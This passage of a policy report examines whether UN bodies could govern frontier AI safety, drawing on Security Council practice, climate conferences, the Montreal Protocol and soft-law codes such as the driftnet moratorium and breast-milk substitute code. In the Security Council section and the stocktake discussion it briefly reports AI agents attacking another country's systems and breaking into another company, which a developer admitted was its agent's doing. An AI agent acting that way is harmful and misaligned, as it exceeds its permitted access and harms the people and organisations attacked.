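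There is also a case for acting early. Security Council Report argues that the dangers of a new technology may become fully visible only after it is in wide use, when they are harder to contain. The Council usually acts in response to crises, an approach poorly suited to this kind of danger.

Critics of a Council role say AI is too broad a subject. A war or a sanctions case involves a particular state, but "AI" covers everything from weather forecasts to missile guidance. Climate change raised a similar problem. In December 2021, twelve of the fifteen members voted for a resolution on its security risks, but Russia vetoed it. A resolution on frontier AI alone would be narrower, but its sponsors would still have to define which models it covered.

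Others think such subjects belong with specialists and in forums where every state has a seat. Governments have made this argument most fully about cyberattacks. At a 2024 Council meeting on ransomware attacks against hospitals, China called the subject highly specialised and technical, and suggested that other platforms would suit it better. Egypt said earlier that year that the Council shouldn't act as "a legislative body" on cyber matters. Brazil warned in 2023 that an additional forum would divert scarce resources and make consensus harder, but accepted that the Council might have to respond to specific incidents with real effects on peace.

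Brazil's distinction between writing general rules and responding to a particular incident seems right for frontier AI. If the Council tried to write general rules for testing, it would face the same complaints it did over resolution 1540, and the United States would almost certainly block the attempt. The Council wouldn't need a theory of AI governance or a definition of a frontier model to respond to a particular incident.

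A cyberattack on Georgia shows what this might look like. In February 2020 Georgia wrote to the Council about an attack the previous October on its government offices, courts and media. Members discussed it in March under "any other business", a slot for matters that aren't on the agenda. Estonia, the United Kingdom and the United States then told reporters that Russian military intelligence was responsible, which Russia denied. The discussion had no formal outcome, but it showed that a small country could get the Council to talk about a cyberattack.

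Australia could have tried something similar in September 2026, though it doesn't appear to have done so. Russia objects to discussing cyberattacks in the Council partly because it is so difficult to prove who carried them out. Australia's case would have been easier in this respect, because the objection mostly doesn't apply when a developer admits that the agent was its own, as OpenAI did after the July attack. But nobody has suggested that the US government told the agents to do anything, so members would have had to decide whether a company's accident is a dispute between states at all.

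A government in that position can also use the directory of contacts for serious cyber incidents that states set up through the Assembly. By January 2026, 121 states had named a contact. Russia advised Lebanon to use the directory in September 2024, after exploding communication devices killed and injured people there. The directory would help Australia reach the right official in Washington the same day, although that official might know no more about the agent than Australia did.

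The argument that AI is too contested for the Council is mostly a prediction about votes, and so far it has been right. The Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* also argues that the Council's permanent membership reflects the world of 1945 and that its diplomacy is slower than the technology. The criticism of its speed is fair, but the objection to its membership is weaker for frontier AI than for most subjects, because any agreement that mattered would need the United States and China, which are both permanent members.

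The Council's record on small arms, such as rifles and pistols, suggests how slowly it can act on a contested subject. It first debated them as a separate theme in 1999. A conference called by the Assembly agreed a programme of action in 2001, but the Council didn't pass its first general resolution on the subject until 2013. Meanwhile, it did more practical work in particular conflicts, through arms embargoes and experts who traced supply routes. The Council could treat AI in the same way, for example by asking sanctions experts to report on how an armed group uses AI models. That would provide evidence of misuse in war zones, but it wouldn't reach the laboratories where companies train and test the models.

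## What do climate conferences show about steering by treaty meeting?

Governments have met under the UN climate convention almost every year since 1995, so they have had far longer to influence emissions than any UN forum has had to influence AI. They have also tried more than one method. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, industrialised countries accepted binding limits on their emissions. The United States never ratified it, developing countries had no limits, and Canada announced its withdrawal in 2011, when it was on course to exceed its limit. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own target instead of negotiating it with the others.

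### Deciding without a vote

Climate COPs have no agreed voting rule, so they decide by consensus. What counts as consensus depends partly on the president of the meeting, who has to judge whether an objection is serious enough to stop a text. At COP30 in Belém, Brazil, in November 2025, the president declared a package of texts adopted even though the European Union and a group of Latin American countries objected to parts of it. Colombia, Panama and Uruguay refused to accept his assurance that the meeting's report would note their concerns, and the session stopped for a while, according to Down To Earth's *COP30*.

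A year later, at COP31 in Antalya, the objections did stop the main text. The Turkish and Australian presidencies wanted two overall political decisions, together called the Antalya Pact. Talks ran almost 50 hours over time, according to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026). The European Union, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others rejected a draft that promoted carbon capture but didn't mention fossil fuels. Governments had agreed to transition away from fossil fuels at COP28 in 2023, but in Antalya they couldn't agree to repeat that commitment.

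Accounts differ on who was to blame for the deadlock. Presidency sources said that Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference to fossil fuels and that the EU then objected to trade provisions, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. The EU said the final text weakened earlier commitments and, according to Down To Earth's *COP31 ends with no major deal*, rejected the argument that reaching consensus is reason enough to accept a weak outcome.

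So ambitious governments can use consensus to block a text, just as reluctant ones can. But blocking helps reluctant governments more, because a government that wants to keep selling oil loses little when a meeting ends without an agreement. In separate talks on cutting emissions, Saudi Arabia and Russia objected to the draft and the parties adopted no decision, according to a Delhi research centre quoted in Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026).

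COP31 did adopt 46 other decisions, according to Daily Sabah's *COP31 adopts 46 climate decisions as Türkiye secures $26B*. Many of these dealt with the conference's own institutions. For example, Libnanews' *COP31* reports that the parties chose the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) to host a centre that gives developing countries technical help. Like the General Assembly, a COP can more easily run the bodies it has created than tell its members what to do at home.

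### The Paris cycle

The Paris Agreement works by pledge and review, in which each state sets its own target and the others look at the result. The cycle goes like this:

1. Every five years, each party submits a national pledge, which should go further than its previous one.
2. Every two years, it reports on its emissions and its progress. Experts review the report, and other governments can ask questions about it.
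3. Every five years, the parties hold a global stocktake, which assesses their collective progress without grading any single country. The first ended in 2023, and the next is due in 2028, according to National Herald's *World must cut emissions by 18 pc by 2030*.
4. Governments take the result into account when they write their next pledges.

The Paris Agreement legally requires each party to submit pledges and report on them, but not to meet its target. The International Court of Justice's 2025 climate opinion does hold states to a standard of due diligence. A committee looks into failures to comply, but Article 15 of the Agreement requires it to be "non-adversarial and non-punitive".

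Many parties have failed even to submit their pledges on time. New targets for 2035 were originally due in February 2025, but by the end of September only 60 parties, covering 63% of global emissions, had submitted or announced one, according to UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025).

### Did the pledges change emissions?

When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, forecasters expected 3 to 3.5°C of warming this century, according to UNEP. Its 2026 projections are 2.8°C under present policies and 2.6°C if governments carry out their pledges, as Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports. The outlook has improved by between 0.2 and 0.9°C, depending on which figures are compared. Some of this improvement comes from changes in UNEP's methods, which UNEP said accounted for a third of the roughly 0.3°C drop in its projections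 in 2025.

Emissions haven't clearly begun to fall. In 2025 they came to about 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that counts other greenhouse gases as the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. That was 0.1 billion tonnes less than in 2024, too small a difference to be sure of. UNEP now considers it impossible to avoid passing 1.5°C, the Agreement's more ambitious goal. To pass it by as little as possible, the world would have to cut emissions from their 2025 level by 18% by 2030 and 45% by 2035. If governments kept all their national pledges, emissions would fall by 5–8% by 2030 and 11–15% by 2035.

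It is much harder to say how much of the progress since 2015 is due to the conferences. Cheaper technology is the obvious alternative explanation. Scripps News' *UN report calls out US emissions* (2026) reports that solar power has grown seven times faster than expected since Paris, and renewable capacity as a whole three times faster. German subsidies and Chinese factories had pushed down the price of solar panels before 2015. A government that builds a solar farm today may simply want the cheapest electricity.

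UNEP credits policies, technology and new climate institutions jointly, without estimating how much each contributed. It also reviewed more than 220 climate policies and found that many had cut emissions, but this doesn't show whether governments adopted them because of the Paris Agreement. To find out, a researcher would want to compare countries that joined the Agreement with similar countries that didn't, but almost every country joined.

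Supporters of the conferences can reasonably reply that diplomacy can help technology spread. When nearly 200 governments promise to cut emissions, a company deciding whether to build a solar factory can be more confident of future demand. The five-year deadline also makes ministries produce a plan they might otherwise postpone.

The latest pledges are less encouraging, though. UNEP found that those submitted since its 2025 report had made a negligible difference to its projections, according to Hindustan Times' *If current policies continue, warming could reach 2.8°C within this century* (2026). Common Dreams' *'Little to No Measurable Progress' on Climate* (2025) says that Climate Action Tracker, a research group that follows 40 countries, reported a fourth straight year of "little to no measurable progress" in its projections. On this evidence, Paris may well have sped up the early changes,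 but another round of pledges doesn't reliably produce further change.

### What the American withdrawals did

The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice, in November 2020 and January 2026. A party must wait three years after the Agreement enters into force for it before giving notice of withdrawal, and the withdrawal takes effect a year after the notice. The United States announced its first exit in June 2017 but couldn't give notice until November 2019. The three years had already passed when it announced its second exit.

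When the United States withdrew for the second time, Donald Trump's administration also reversed climate policy at home, ordering coal plants to stay open longer and ending tax credits for wind and solar projects. UNEP estimates that these changes will add about 0.9 billion tonnes to world emissions in 2030 and 1.5 billion in 2035, according to Último Segundo's *Emissões devem cair 18% até 2030 para frear aquecimento, diz ONU* (2026). The 2035 increase is roughly 2.5% of current world emissions.

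Leaving the Agreement probably didn't cause most of this. The same administration chose both the exit and the coal policy, and it could have kept the coal plants open without leaving, since the Agreement's targets aren't binding. The withdrawal is better evidence that membership didn't restrain a government that had changed its mind.

The Agreement survived the loss of the world's second-largest emitter. American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, but the other major economies cut their emissions or slowed the growth in them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. is a big reason for the world losing ground* (2026). The climate scientist Johan Rockström suspects that the full damage is larger than UNEP's estimate, because other countries ease off when the biggest historical polluter does little. But UNEP's 2025 report found that lower emissions elsewhere would probably outweigh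 the American reversals in the coming years, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP*.

The withdrawal also made one measure of compliance look better. The gap between what countries had pledged and what their policies would deliver narrowed in 2026, largely because UNEP had removed the American pledge from the calculation, Mail & Guardian reports. Similarly, if the AI developer furthest from keeping a voluntary promise withdrew it, the average record of the remaining developers would improve even if none of them had become more careful.

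### Does shaming work?

The Paris Agreement has no penalties, so it relies largely on governments wanting to avoid criticism. Tingley and Tomz tested one part of this in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, namely whether Americans would think less of their own government if foreign countries criticised it for breaking its pledge.

In the first of four survey experiments, 2,884 American adults read about a future in which the United States had joined the Agreement and pledged to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 25%. Participants then read that the government had passed no new laws, laws that would cut emissions by 5%, or laws that would cut them by the full 25%. Half also read that many countries said the United States should be ashamed of itself. The researchers assigned these versions at random, so differences in the answers should come from what people had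 read.

| What the government did | Approved, without shaming | Approved, with shaming |
|---|---|---|
| Passed no new laws | 17% | 16% |
| Cut emissions by 5% | 64% | 42% |
| Cut emissions by 25% | 73% | 70% |

Shaming by other countries made a large difference to a government's popularity only when the government had kept part of its promise. Without shaming, a government that delivered everything it had promised was just nine points more popular than one that delivered a fifth. If other countries criticised only the government that fell short, the gap would be around thirty points.

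Shaming also had almost no effect on approval of a government that did nothing, partly because so few people approved of that government to begin with. This doesn't mean Americans were content with inaction.

The second and third experiments showed that a government can reduce the damage from shaming. When the government that had cut emissions by 5% apologised and promised to do more, the damage shrank from 22 points to eight. Telling foreigners not to meddle reduced it only to 16 points. Tingley and Tomz say they don't know how long the public would keep accepting apologies if no action followed.

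The effect of shaming depended more on the audience's politics than on which country did the criticizing. In the first experiment, shaming cut approval of the half-measure by 24 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans. In the fourth, criticism from American allies was not significantly more effective than criticism from other countries.

These experiments show what could happen under good conditions. Every participant in the shamed groups read about the foreign criticism, whereas many real voters would never hear of it. People who disapprove of a policy in a survey may also still vote for the politician responsible, and the experiments covered only one country. People who work on climate policy are fairly optimistic about the method. In a survey described in UC San Diego's *naming and shaming can be effective to get countries to act*, 57% of them expected it to substantially affect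 their own country's performance. But they work with people who pay attention to such criticism, so they may overestimate its effect.

For frontier AI, the most promising target would be a developer that has committed to outside testing of every model but only gets it for some, because the public might otherwise give it most of the credit. But the participants in the experiments knew exactly what the government had promised and how much it had delivered, and outsiders rarely know that about an AI company.

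### How the ozone treaty got further

The Montreal Protocol, a separate environmental treaty, has a much stronger record. Governments agreed to it in 1987 to protect the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The damage came mainly from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam.

The parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten limits without everyone's agreement. Under Article 2, they must first try for consensus. If that fails, a two-thirds majority can lower the permitted production and consumption of any chemical the treaty already controls, as long as it includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the others. The new limit then binds all parties, including those that voted against it, normally six months after official notice. The parties seem never to have needed such a vote, but a government that holds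 out knows the others could outvote it, which isn't a risk at a climate COP.

The parties cannot use this power to bring a new chemical under control. For that, they have to amend the treaty, and an amendment binds only the countries that ratify it.

This was easier because a few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the American company DuPont alone made about a quarter. DuPont dropped its opposition to international limits in 1986 and promised in 1988 to stop making CFCs. It expected to sell the substitutes, so a worldwide phase-out suited it better than an American one that let foreign rivals keep selling CFCs.

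Governments also gave outsiders a reason to join. Article 4 bans trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so a country that stayed out would lose suppliers and customers. Poorer countries objected that they would be paying to fix a problem richer ones had caused. In 1990 the parties set up a fund to cover the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. China joined the Protocol in 1991 and India in 1992.

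The parties have since phased out about 99% of the ozone-destroying chemicals they control. In their 2022 assessment, the Protocol's scientific advisers expected the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition over most of the world by about 2040.

Outsiders can also catch cheating by sampling the air, which doesn't require a factory's permission. In 2018, scientists used air samples to show that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, although governments were reporting almost no production. A year later, researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions dropped after the findings became public and the Chinese authorities acted.

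The ozone treaty's design may not fully explain its success. Substitutes became available within a few years, CFCs were a small part of the economy, and the American government had calculated that the benefits of acting, even alone, would far exceed the cost. Fossil fuels supply most of the world's energy, so a voting rule copied from the ozone treaty might have kept the large emitters out of the climate treaty. Still, the ozone treaty's trade ban and fund changed what governments stood to gain by joining, and the Paris Agreement has nothing as strong as the trade ban.

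### What climate conferences have done about AI

AI has come up at the last three climate conferences, mainly as a user of electricity and water and as a tool for cutting emissions.

At COP29 in Baku in November 2024, the hosts presented a Declaration on Green Digital Action. Its endorsements represented more than 1,000 governments, companies and other organisations, according to IT-Online's *COP29* (2024). Its eight objectives include running digital infrastructure on clean energy, measuring the climate impact of technology and making useful tools available to developing countries.

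*Keeping cool on a hotter planet* (de Carvalho, 2025) reports that AI wasn't part of the formal negotiations at COP30 but featured in the Action Agenda, a programme of voluntary initiatives that runs alongside them. The Associated Press counted at least 24 sessions related to AI in the first week, according to The Independent's *Artificial intelligence sparks debate at COP30 climate talks in Brazil*. One project on water scarcity in Laos won a prize, and a data scientist with the German delegation was building an app to help small delegations get through hundreds of official documents. *At COP30 in Brazil, Tech’s Role in the Climate Crisis* (Martins, 2025) reports that few people came to a press conference campaigners held about AI's threats to the climate.

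COP31 produced the most specific text so far, the Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge, launched on 16 November 2026. WAM's *COP31’s Antalya AI Pledge to tackle artificial intelligence’s climate footprint* (2026) lists its four areas:

- cleaner power and more efficient data centres
- sustainable design and purchasing, including less electronic waste
- assessing and reporting AI's environmental impact
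- money and infrastructure for using AI against climate change, mainly in developing countries

The pledge is voluntary and creates no new obligations, according to Infobae's *Los participantes en la COP31 suscriben una declaración* (2026). Turkey's technology minister said at the launch that it had 80 endorsements, according to The Straits Times' *UN climate chief highlights AI’s ‘potential’ and ‘peril’ at COP31*. Only 11 of the signatories were governments, according to Discover Magazine's *A Global Pledge to Combat the Environmental Impact of AI* (2026), and the United States and China weren't among them. China's Alibaba was the only big technology company to sign. A business association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta also signed, but that doesn't commit each member. An expert at the research organisation World Resources Institute said the pledge was a step in the right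 direction but had no mechanism to hold anyone to account.

None of this addresses whether a frontier model is safe. In the pledge, "responsible AI" means AI that uses less power, water and material, so a developer could meet every commitment while training a model that helps people build biological weapons.

A separate set of guidelines launched at COP31 does concern how AI models behave, but its purpose is to protect information about the climate. HeadTopics' *COP31 Launches Antalya AI Pledge and Global Guidance on AI Transparency* reports that the guidelines ask AI companies to show the sources of their models' answers, disclose uncertainty and avoid putting agreement with users ahead of accuracy. The guidelines came from an initiative led by the UN, its culture agency UNESCO and Brazil, so the parties to the climate treaties didn't adopt them.

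Reporting on energy could have a side benefit for safety. If companies disclosed how much power each data centre uses, other governments would have a better idea of where anyone could train a very large model, though they still wouldn't know what the model could do.

### What would carry over to frontier AI

Frontier AI resembles the ozone problem in some ways, and in others it is harder than either of the environmental ones.

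| | Climate | Ozone | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sources | Almost every economy | A few chemical companies | A few developers, mostly in two countries |
| What states can count | Tonnes of greenhouse gas | Tonnes of each chemical | Nothing agreed |
| Independent checks | Fuel records, satellites, air samples | Trade records, air samples | Mostly what developers share |
| How quickly the subject changes | Decades | Years | Months |

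The small number of developers is the best reason for optimism. A climate treaty has to influence millions of factories, farms and drivers, while a rule on testing frontier models could work if a handful of companies followed it. Some of those companies want common rules, much as DuPont did, but DuPont could profit from a replacement for CFCs. Frontier developers sell the capability that creates the danger, and nobody has a harmless substitute for it.

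AI pledges would be hard to compare because AI has no unit like the tonne of carbon dioxide, which has the same effect on the climate whoever emits it. The closest candidate is training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, which the European Union already uses as a legal threshold. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer calculations, and two models trained with the same amount of compute can differ greatly in how dangerous they are. Counting incidents would be worse, because a company that pledged to halve its serious incidents could meet the pledge by looking for fewer of them.

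A five-yearly stocktake would also be far too slow for AI. If governments had copied the Paris cycle and held their first AI stocktake in 2023, a year after ChatGPT came out, it would not have covered AI agents breaking into another company, and the second would not be due until 2028. The ozone treaty's method suits AI better because its parties meet every year and a new limit can take effect within months.

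A trade ban could in theory apply to advanced chips or to the right to sell AI services. The ozone treaty's trade ban was effective because the largest producers and markets had joined the treaty. If the United States and China stayed out of an AI treaty, a trade ban would cut its members off from most frontier models. Members with large markets, such as the European Union, could still require safety tests as a condition of sale.

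A fund would be easier to agree on, because developing countries have asked for help with AI at every UN meeting on the subject. But it would do less for AI safety than the ozone fund did for the ozone layer. China and India could have become huge producers of CFCs, so paying them to switch prevented much damage. Most countries that would receive money from an AI fund are unlikely to train a frontier model soon.

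Some people have proposed an AI convention with its own COP. States that want one would be wise to write the voting rule into the treaty, since the climate parties left theirs for later. The United States and China would be unlikely to accept a rule that let 190 other countries tighten limits on their companies. The original 1987 ozone rule addressed a similar worry by requiring any majority to include countries responsible for at least half of consumption of the controlled substances. Weighting votes in an AI treaty by each country's share of frontier development would prevent a state with no developers from blocking a decision alone, but it might let the United States do so.

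## When has soft pressure from UN bodies changed conduct?

Governments that can't agree on a treaty can still adopt a non-binding text. UN bodies have produced thousands of these, and a few have clearly changed what companies or states did. The four below range in effect from a near-complete ban to almost nothing, so comparing them gives some idea of what soft pressure needs to succeed.

| Text | Body and vote | Route to a result | Result |
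|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium on large driftnets, 1991 | General Assembly, no vote | American trade sanctions | Most fleets stopped |
| Code on marketing breast-milk substitutes, 1981 | World Health Assembly, 118–1 | Consumer boycott, then national laws | 146 states have some of it in law, but breaches are common |
| Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, 2011 | Human Rights Council, no vote | National and EU laws | Some large companies have legal duties, which the EU has since narrowed |
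| Declaration on Human Cloning, 2005 | General Assembly, 84–34–37 | The text alone | Hardly any change |

### The driftnet moratorium

In the 1980s, boats from Japan, South Korea and Taiwan fished for squid and tuna across the Pacific with driftnets, which hang in the water like curtains and catch whatever swims into them. The nets also killed dolphins, seabirds and turtles. They could be more than 48 km long, according to the UN General Assembly's *United Nations Resolution 44/225 On Large-Scale Pelagic Driftnet Fishing* (1989).

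In that resolution, the UN General Assembly recommended a moratorium from 30 June 1992 unless governments took effective conservation measures based on sound data. The fishing states therefore had to show that their method could be made safe. Scientists reviewed the North Pacific data in Canada in June 1991 and presented it in Tokyo that November.

The UN General Assembly's *Large-scale pelagic drift-net fishing and its impact on the living marine resources* (1991), usually called resolution 46/215, removed the exemption, partly on the grounds that the evidence "has not demonstrated that the impact can be fully prevented". Governments were to halve their driftnet fishing by 30 June 1992 and stop it on the high seas by 31 December. The Assembly also asked governments, campaign groups and scientific institutions to report breaches to the Secretary-General. It addressed "all members of the international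 community", a phrase wide enough to cover Taiwan, which had a large fleet but no UN seat.

Most of the driftnet fishing stopped. The large Asian fleets gave up driftnets in the North Pacific by the deadline, and driftnetting in the South Pacific had ended before the resolution. Salem Press' *Great Events from History* reports that compliance varied, but that most nations honoured the ban a year after the resolution. The main exception was in the Mediterranean, where several hundred Italian boats carried on.

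American trade sanctions probably deserve most of the credit. The United States had threatened driftnetting countries with trade measures since a 1987 law. In November 1992, eight weeks before the deadline, it passed a stronger one, which the US fisheries agency NOAA describes as intended to enforce resolution 46/215. The penalties build up in stages:

1. The Secretary of Commerce publishes a list of nations whose boats use large driftnets on the high seas, under U.S. Code's *16 USC 1826a*.
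2. The United States denies those nations' driftnet boats the use of its ports.
3. If talks fail, the president bans imports of fish from the country.
4. If that fails too, the president may embargo other goods, as far as trade rules allow.

Japan had already announced in November 1991 that it would stop, so the 1992 law can't explain its decision, but the earlier threats may. Italy is a rough comparison. The same resolution applied to it, but the United States didn't put it on the list until 1996, after conservation groups sued and a court ordered the listing. Italy agreed that summer to convert its fleet, though some boats kept using the nets illegally for years.

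The United States was also behind both the resolution and the sanctions. Congress records in the U.S. Code that the Assembly adopted its driftnet resolutions at the request of the United States and other concerned nations. In the South Pacific, a regional treaty banning long driftnets, in force since May 1991, better explains the change in conduct than either the resolution or the sanctions.

The UN text still seems to have helped. It set the same deadline for every fleet, and Japan could accept a worldwide ban with less embarrassment than an American order. It probably also made the sanctions easier to defend. In 1991 a trade panel had ruled against an American ban on Mexican tuna caught by methods that killed dolphins. A penalty that backed an agreed UN standard looked less like protectionism.

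### The code on breast-milk substitutes

In the 1970s, campaigners accused companies of persuading mothers in poor countries to give up breastfeeding for infant formula, which can cause malnutrition and death when families mix it with dirty water or dilute it too much. Nestlé, the Swiss food company, had about half the market in developing countries, according to EBSCO. The industry adopted its own voluntary code in 1975, but campaigners found that the promotion continued, and in 1977 they began boycotting Nestlé.

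The formula companies accepted general recommendations more readily than detailed ones. At an October 1979 meeting held by the World Health Organization (WHO) and the UN children's agency, UNICEF, the industry agreed to follow the recommendations made there. Within four months Nestlé and three American companies had withdrawn their pledge, according to the campaign network WABA. By then officials were turning the recommendations into a code of conduct, which a manager at a British formula company called "wholly irresponsible" in Multinational Monitor's *Companies Reject Code* (1980). The chief executives who asked the Security Council for AI safeguards in September 2026 have not yet had to respond to a draft that detailed.

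The World Health Assembly, where WHO's member states meet, adopted the International Code of Marketing of Breast-milk Substitutes in May 1981 by 118 votes to 1 (Time, *In Geneva it was the U.S. against the world*). The American delegate objected to WHO's "involvement in commercial codes" (Common Dreams, 2018). His successors make a similar argument about the UN and AI.

The Assembly could have adopted the Code as a regulation under WHO's constitution, but it chose a recommendation, which does not bind companies by itself (*The implementation Process of the International Code of Marketing*, 2024). The Code still sets precise rules for companies, which should not advertise formula to the public or give free samples to mothers or gifts to health workers. Governments should put these rules into law, but companies should follow them "independently of any other measures taken" (quoted in The Corner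 House's *Codes in Context*).

Nestlé agreed in January 1984 to follow the Code everywhere except in Western Europe, and the boycott ended that year. Campaigners had boycotted Nestlé for four years before the Code existed without getting such a promise, and Nestlé made it only after the Code had existed for more than two and a half years. So neither the boycott nor the Code seems to have been enough alone. The boycott gave Nestlé a reason to settle with campaigners, who could use the Code as a detailed standard for the settlement.

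Sikkink (1986), in *Codes of Conduct for Transnational Corporations*, credited an unusually favourable combination of circumstances: experts largely agreed about the harm, campaigners had a good strategy, the companies were vulnerable to pressure and the negotiations were short. She doubted that other industries, such as pharmaceuticals, would be as easy.

States were slow to write the Code into law. The number with some part of it in law rose from 103 in 2011 to 135 in 2016, according to UN News' *Most countries lack adequate laws to protect and promote breastfeeding* (2016). The number reached 146 by March 2024, but only 33 of those states had laws that closely matched the Code, and another 48 had no legal measures, according to Dairy Business MEA's *WHO report highlights gaps in implementation of Breast-Milk Substitute marketing regulations* (2024). *High rates of International Code violations*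 lists the United States and Canada among the states with no legal measures in 2022.

Breaches of the Code remain common more than forty years after its adoption. *Global evidence of persistent violations of the International Code of Marketing* (Becker, Zambrano and colleagues, 2022) found 153 studies documenting breaches in at least 95 countries. Most of the studies date from after 2010, perhaps only because more people were looking. The *BMS Index 2024* (2024), from the non-profit group ATNI, scored 18 companies that together account for about three-quarters of world sales. The best company scored 37% and eight scored zero. Some companies object that they obey local law and that ATNI judges them against guidance instead, according to NutraIngredients' *Danone, Nestlé, Kraft Heinz baby food ‘unfit for promotion’* (2024).

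But these figures can't show what marketing would look like without the Code. Comparing countries comes closer. *Violations of the International Code of Marketing of Breast-milk Substitutes* (Lutter, Hernández-Cordero and colleagues, 2022) combined surveys of 3,124 mothers in eight countries, 64% of whom had seen or heard formula promotion in the previous six months. The share was 87% in Chile, which had the weakest law of the eight, and 44% in the Philippines, which had the strongest and where surveyors found no promotions in the shops they visited. Countries with stronger laws tended to have fewer breaches, but with only eight countries the link was not statistically significant.

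Companies also adapt to the rules. More than half of the 1,614 breaches ATNI counted in five countries involved "growing-up milks" for children aged one to three. ATNI takes this as a sign that stricter laws on infant formula have worked, but companies may also have moved their advertising to a product the laws cover less well.

Evidence on children's health is thinner. WHO's *World Breastfeeding Week* (2026) reports that 54% of babies are exclusively breastfed in countries with laws close to the Code, compared with 24% in countries with no law. These countries also differ in many other ways, including income and maternity leave, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the law.

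Lima Constantino, Pichler and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of the implementation of the international code of marketing*, tried to avoid this problem for Ghana and Tanzania. They compared each country with a weighted average of twenty countries without such laws, chosen so that the average had closely followed the country's child deaths before its law. After the laws, deaths from pneumonia and similar infections fell further in both countries than in the average, as did deaths from diarrhoea in Tanzania. The researchers found no significant effect on child deaths overall. The results for infections only just passed the usual test of significance, but a comparison with twenty countries could hardly have produced a stronger result.

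### The Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights

Whereas the formula case involved one industry, norms drafted by a group of UN human rights experts in 2003 would have placed duties directly on companies in every industry. Business groups opposed them and governments declined to adopt them. The Secretary-General then appointed John Ruggie, a Harvard political scientist, who spent six years looking for something that states and companies would both accept. The Human Rights Council, a UN body of 47 states, endorsed his Guiding Principles in June 2011 without a vote.

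Under the Principles, states have a duty to protect people from abuse by companies, companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, and victims need access to a remedy. Ruggie mainly asks companies to carry out due diligence. A clothing company, for example, should find out whether its suppliers' factories are safe, act on what it finds, check whether that worked and report on it. The Principles let the company decide how much checking is enough.

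Several governments later turned due diligence into law. France passed a law in 2017 that makes its largest companies publish and carry out a "vigilance plan" for their subsidiaries and suppliers. In 2023 a Paris court ordered La Poste, the postal group, to improve its plan. Germany passed its own law in 2021, and the European Union adopted a directive in 2024 that was to cover thousands of companies.

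The Rana Plaza disaster and the campaign that followed it probably did more than the Principles to make French legislators act. The building, in Bangladesh, collapsed in April 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers who supplied Western brands. The Principles had more influence on the content of the legislation, since the drafters in Paris and Brussels cited them and borrowed their central idea.

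A norm that took more than a decade to become law can still lose much of its reach in a year. In December 2025, EU lawmakers agreed to limit the directive to companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, up from 1,000 employees and €450 million. They also delayed the first duties until 2029 and dropped an EU-wide rule on when victims could sue. Companies had complained about the directive's cost, the French president and the German chancellor had both called for scrapping it, and the United States had raised it in trade talks.

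The limited evidence on what companies do is discouraging. In 2020 the Corporate Human Rights Benchmark assessed 229 large companies, and nearly half scored zero on due diligence. In a survey for the European Commission the same year, just over a third of businesses said they carried out due diligence on all their human rights and environmental impacts. Benchmarks of this kind rely heavily on what companies publish, so even a high score doesn't show that workers are safer.

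Google and Microsoft have publicly committed to the Principles, and a company could apply due diligence to the risk that its model helps an attacker. But the Principles contain no test that a model must pass, and a developer could follow them conscientiously and still disagree with its critics about what is safe.

### The cloning declaration

In 2001 governments at the UN began work on a treaty against human cloning. Almost all of them wanted to ban reproductive cloning, which would produce a baby with the same genes as an existing person. They disagreed about therapeutic cloning, in which researchers make a cloned embryo to obtain cells for medicine. The United States wanted to ban both. Britain, Belgium and others were willing to ban only reproductive cloning, and the treaty failed.

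The Assembly adopted a declaration instead, in March 2005. UN News' *General Assembly approves declaration banning all forms of cloning* (2005) gives the vote as 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions and 36 states absent, so fewer than half of the UN's members voted for it. The UN Information Service's *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly* (2005) quotes the declaration as calling on states to ban all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity" or with protecting human life. A government that considered therapeutic cloning compatible with human dignity could read this wording as allowing the practice to continue.

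India immediately told the General Assembly that the UN declaration on human cloning had not changed its approach, according to the United Nations. Britain and other countries that allowed therapeutic cloning said the declaration would make no difference to research already under way, the Progress Educational Trust reported.

Even the United States, the declaration's main backer, didn't carry it out. Congress never passed a federal ban on cloning, and in 2013 researchers in Oregon became the first to obtain stem cells from cloned human embryos. Interest in the technique had declined by then, but more likely because scientists had learned in 2007 to make similar cells from ordinary skin, without an embryo, than because of the declaration.

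The split vote is only part of the explanation. The vote on the Code on formula was also split, but only the United States opposed it, whereas 34 states voted against the cloning declaration, including many that allowed the research. The declaration also combined a ban that almost everyone wanted with one that many rejected. Belgium's representative regretted that the text had divided states instead of uniting them. A declaration against reproductive cloning alone might have passed by consensus, though it would mostly have confirmed what governments already intended.

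### Five conditions, and how frontier AI compares

The two texts that changed conduct most called for a specific change that outsiders could observe, and someone was able to penalize those who refused. Campaigners kept up the pressure, and those who complied could stay in business. The ratings below are judgements. Four cases are too few to prove which conditions are necessary, and the selection may favour successes, since people remember the driftnet ban partly because it worked.

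| Condition | Driftnets | Formula | Guiding Principles | Cloning | Frontier AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise demand | Strong | Strong | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Observable conduct | Strong | Strong | Partial | Partial | Weak |
| Willing enforcer | Strong | Partial | Partial | Weak | Weak |
| Organised campaigners | Strong | Strong | Strong | Partial | Partial |
| Affordable compliance | Partial | Strong | Partial | Weak | Partial |

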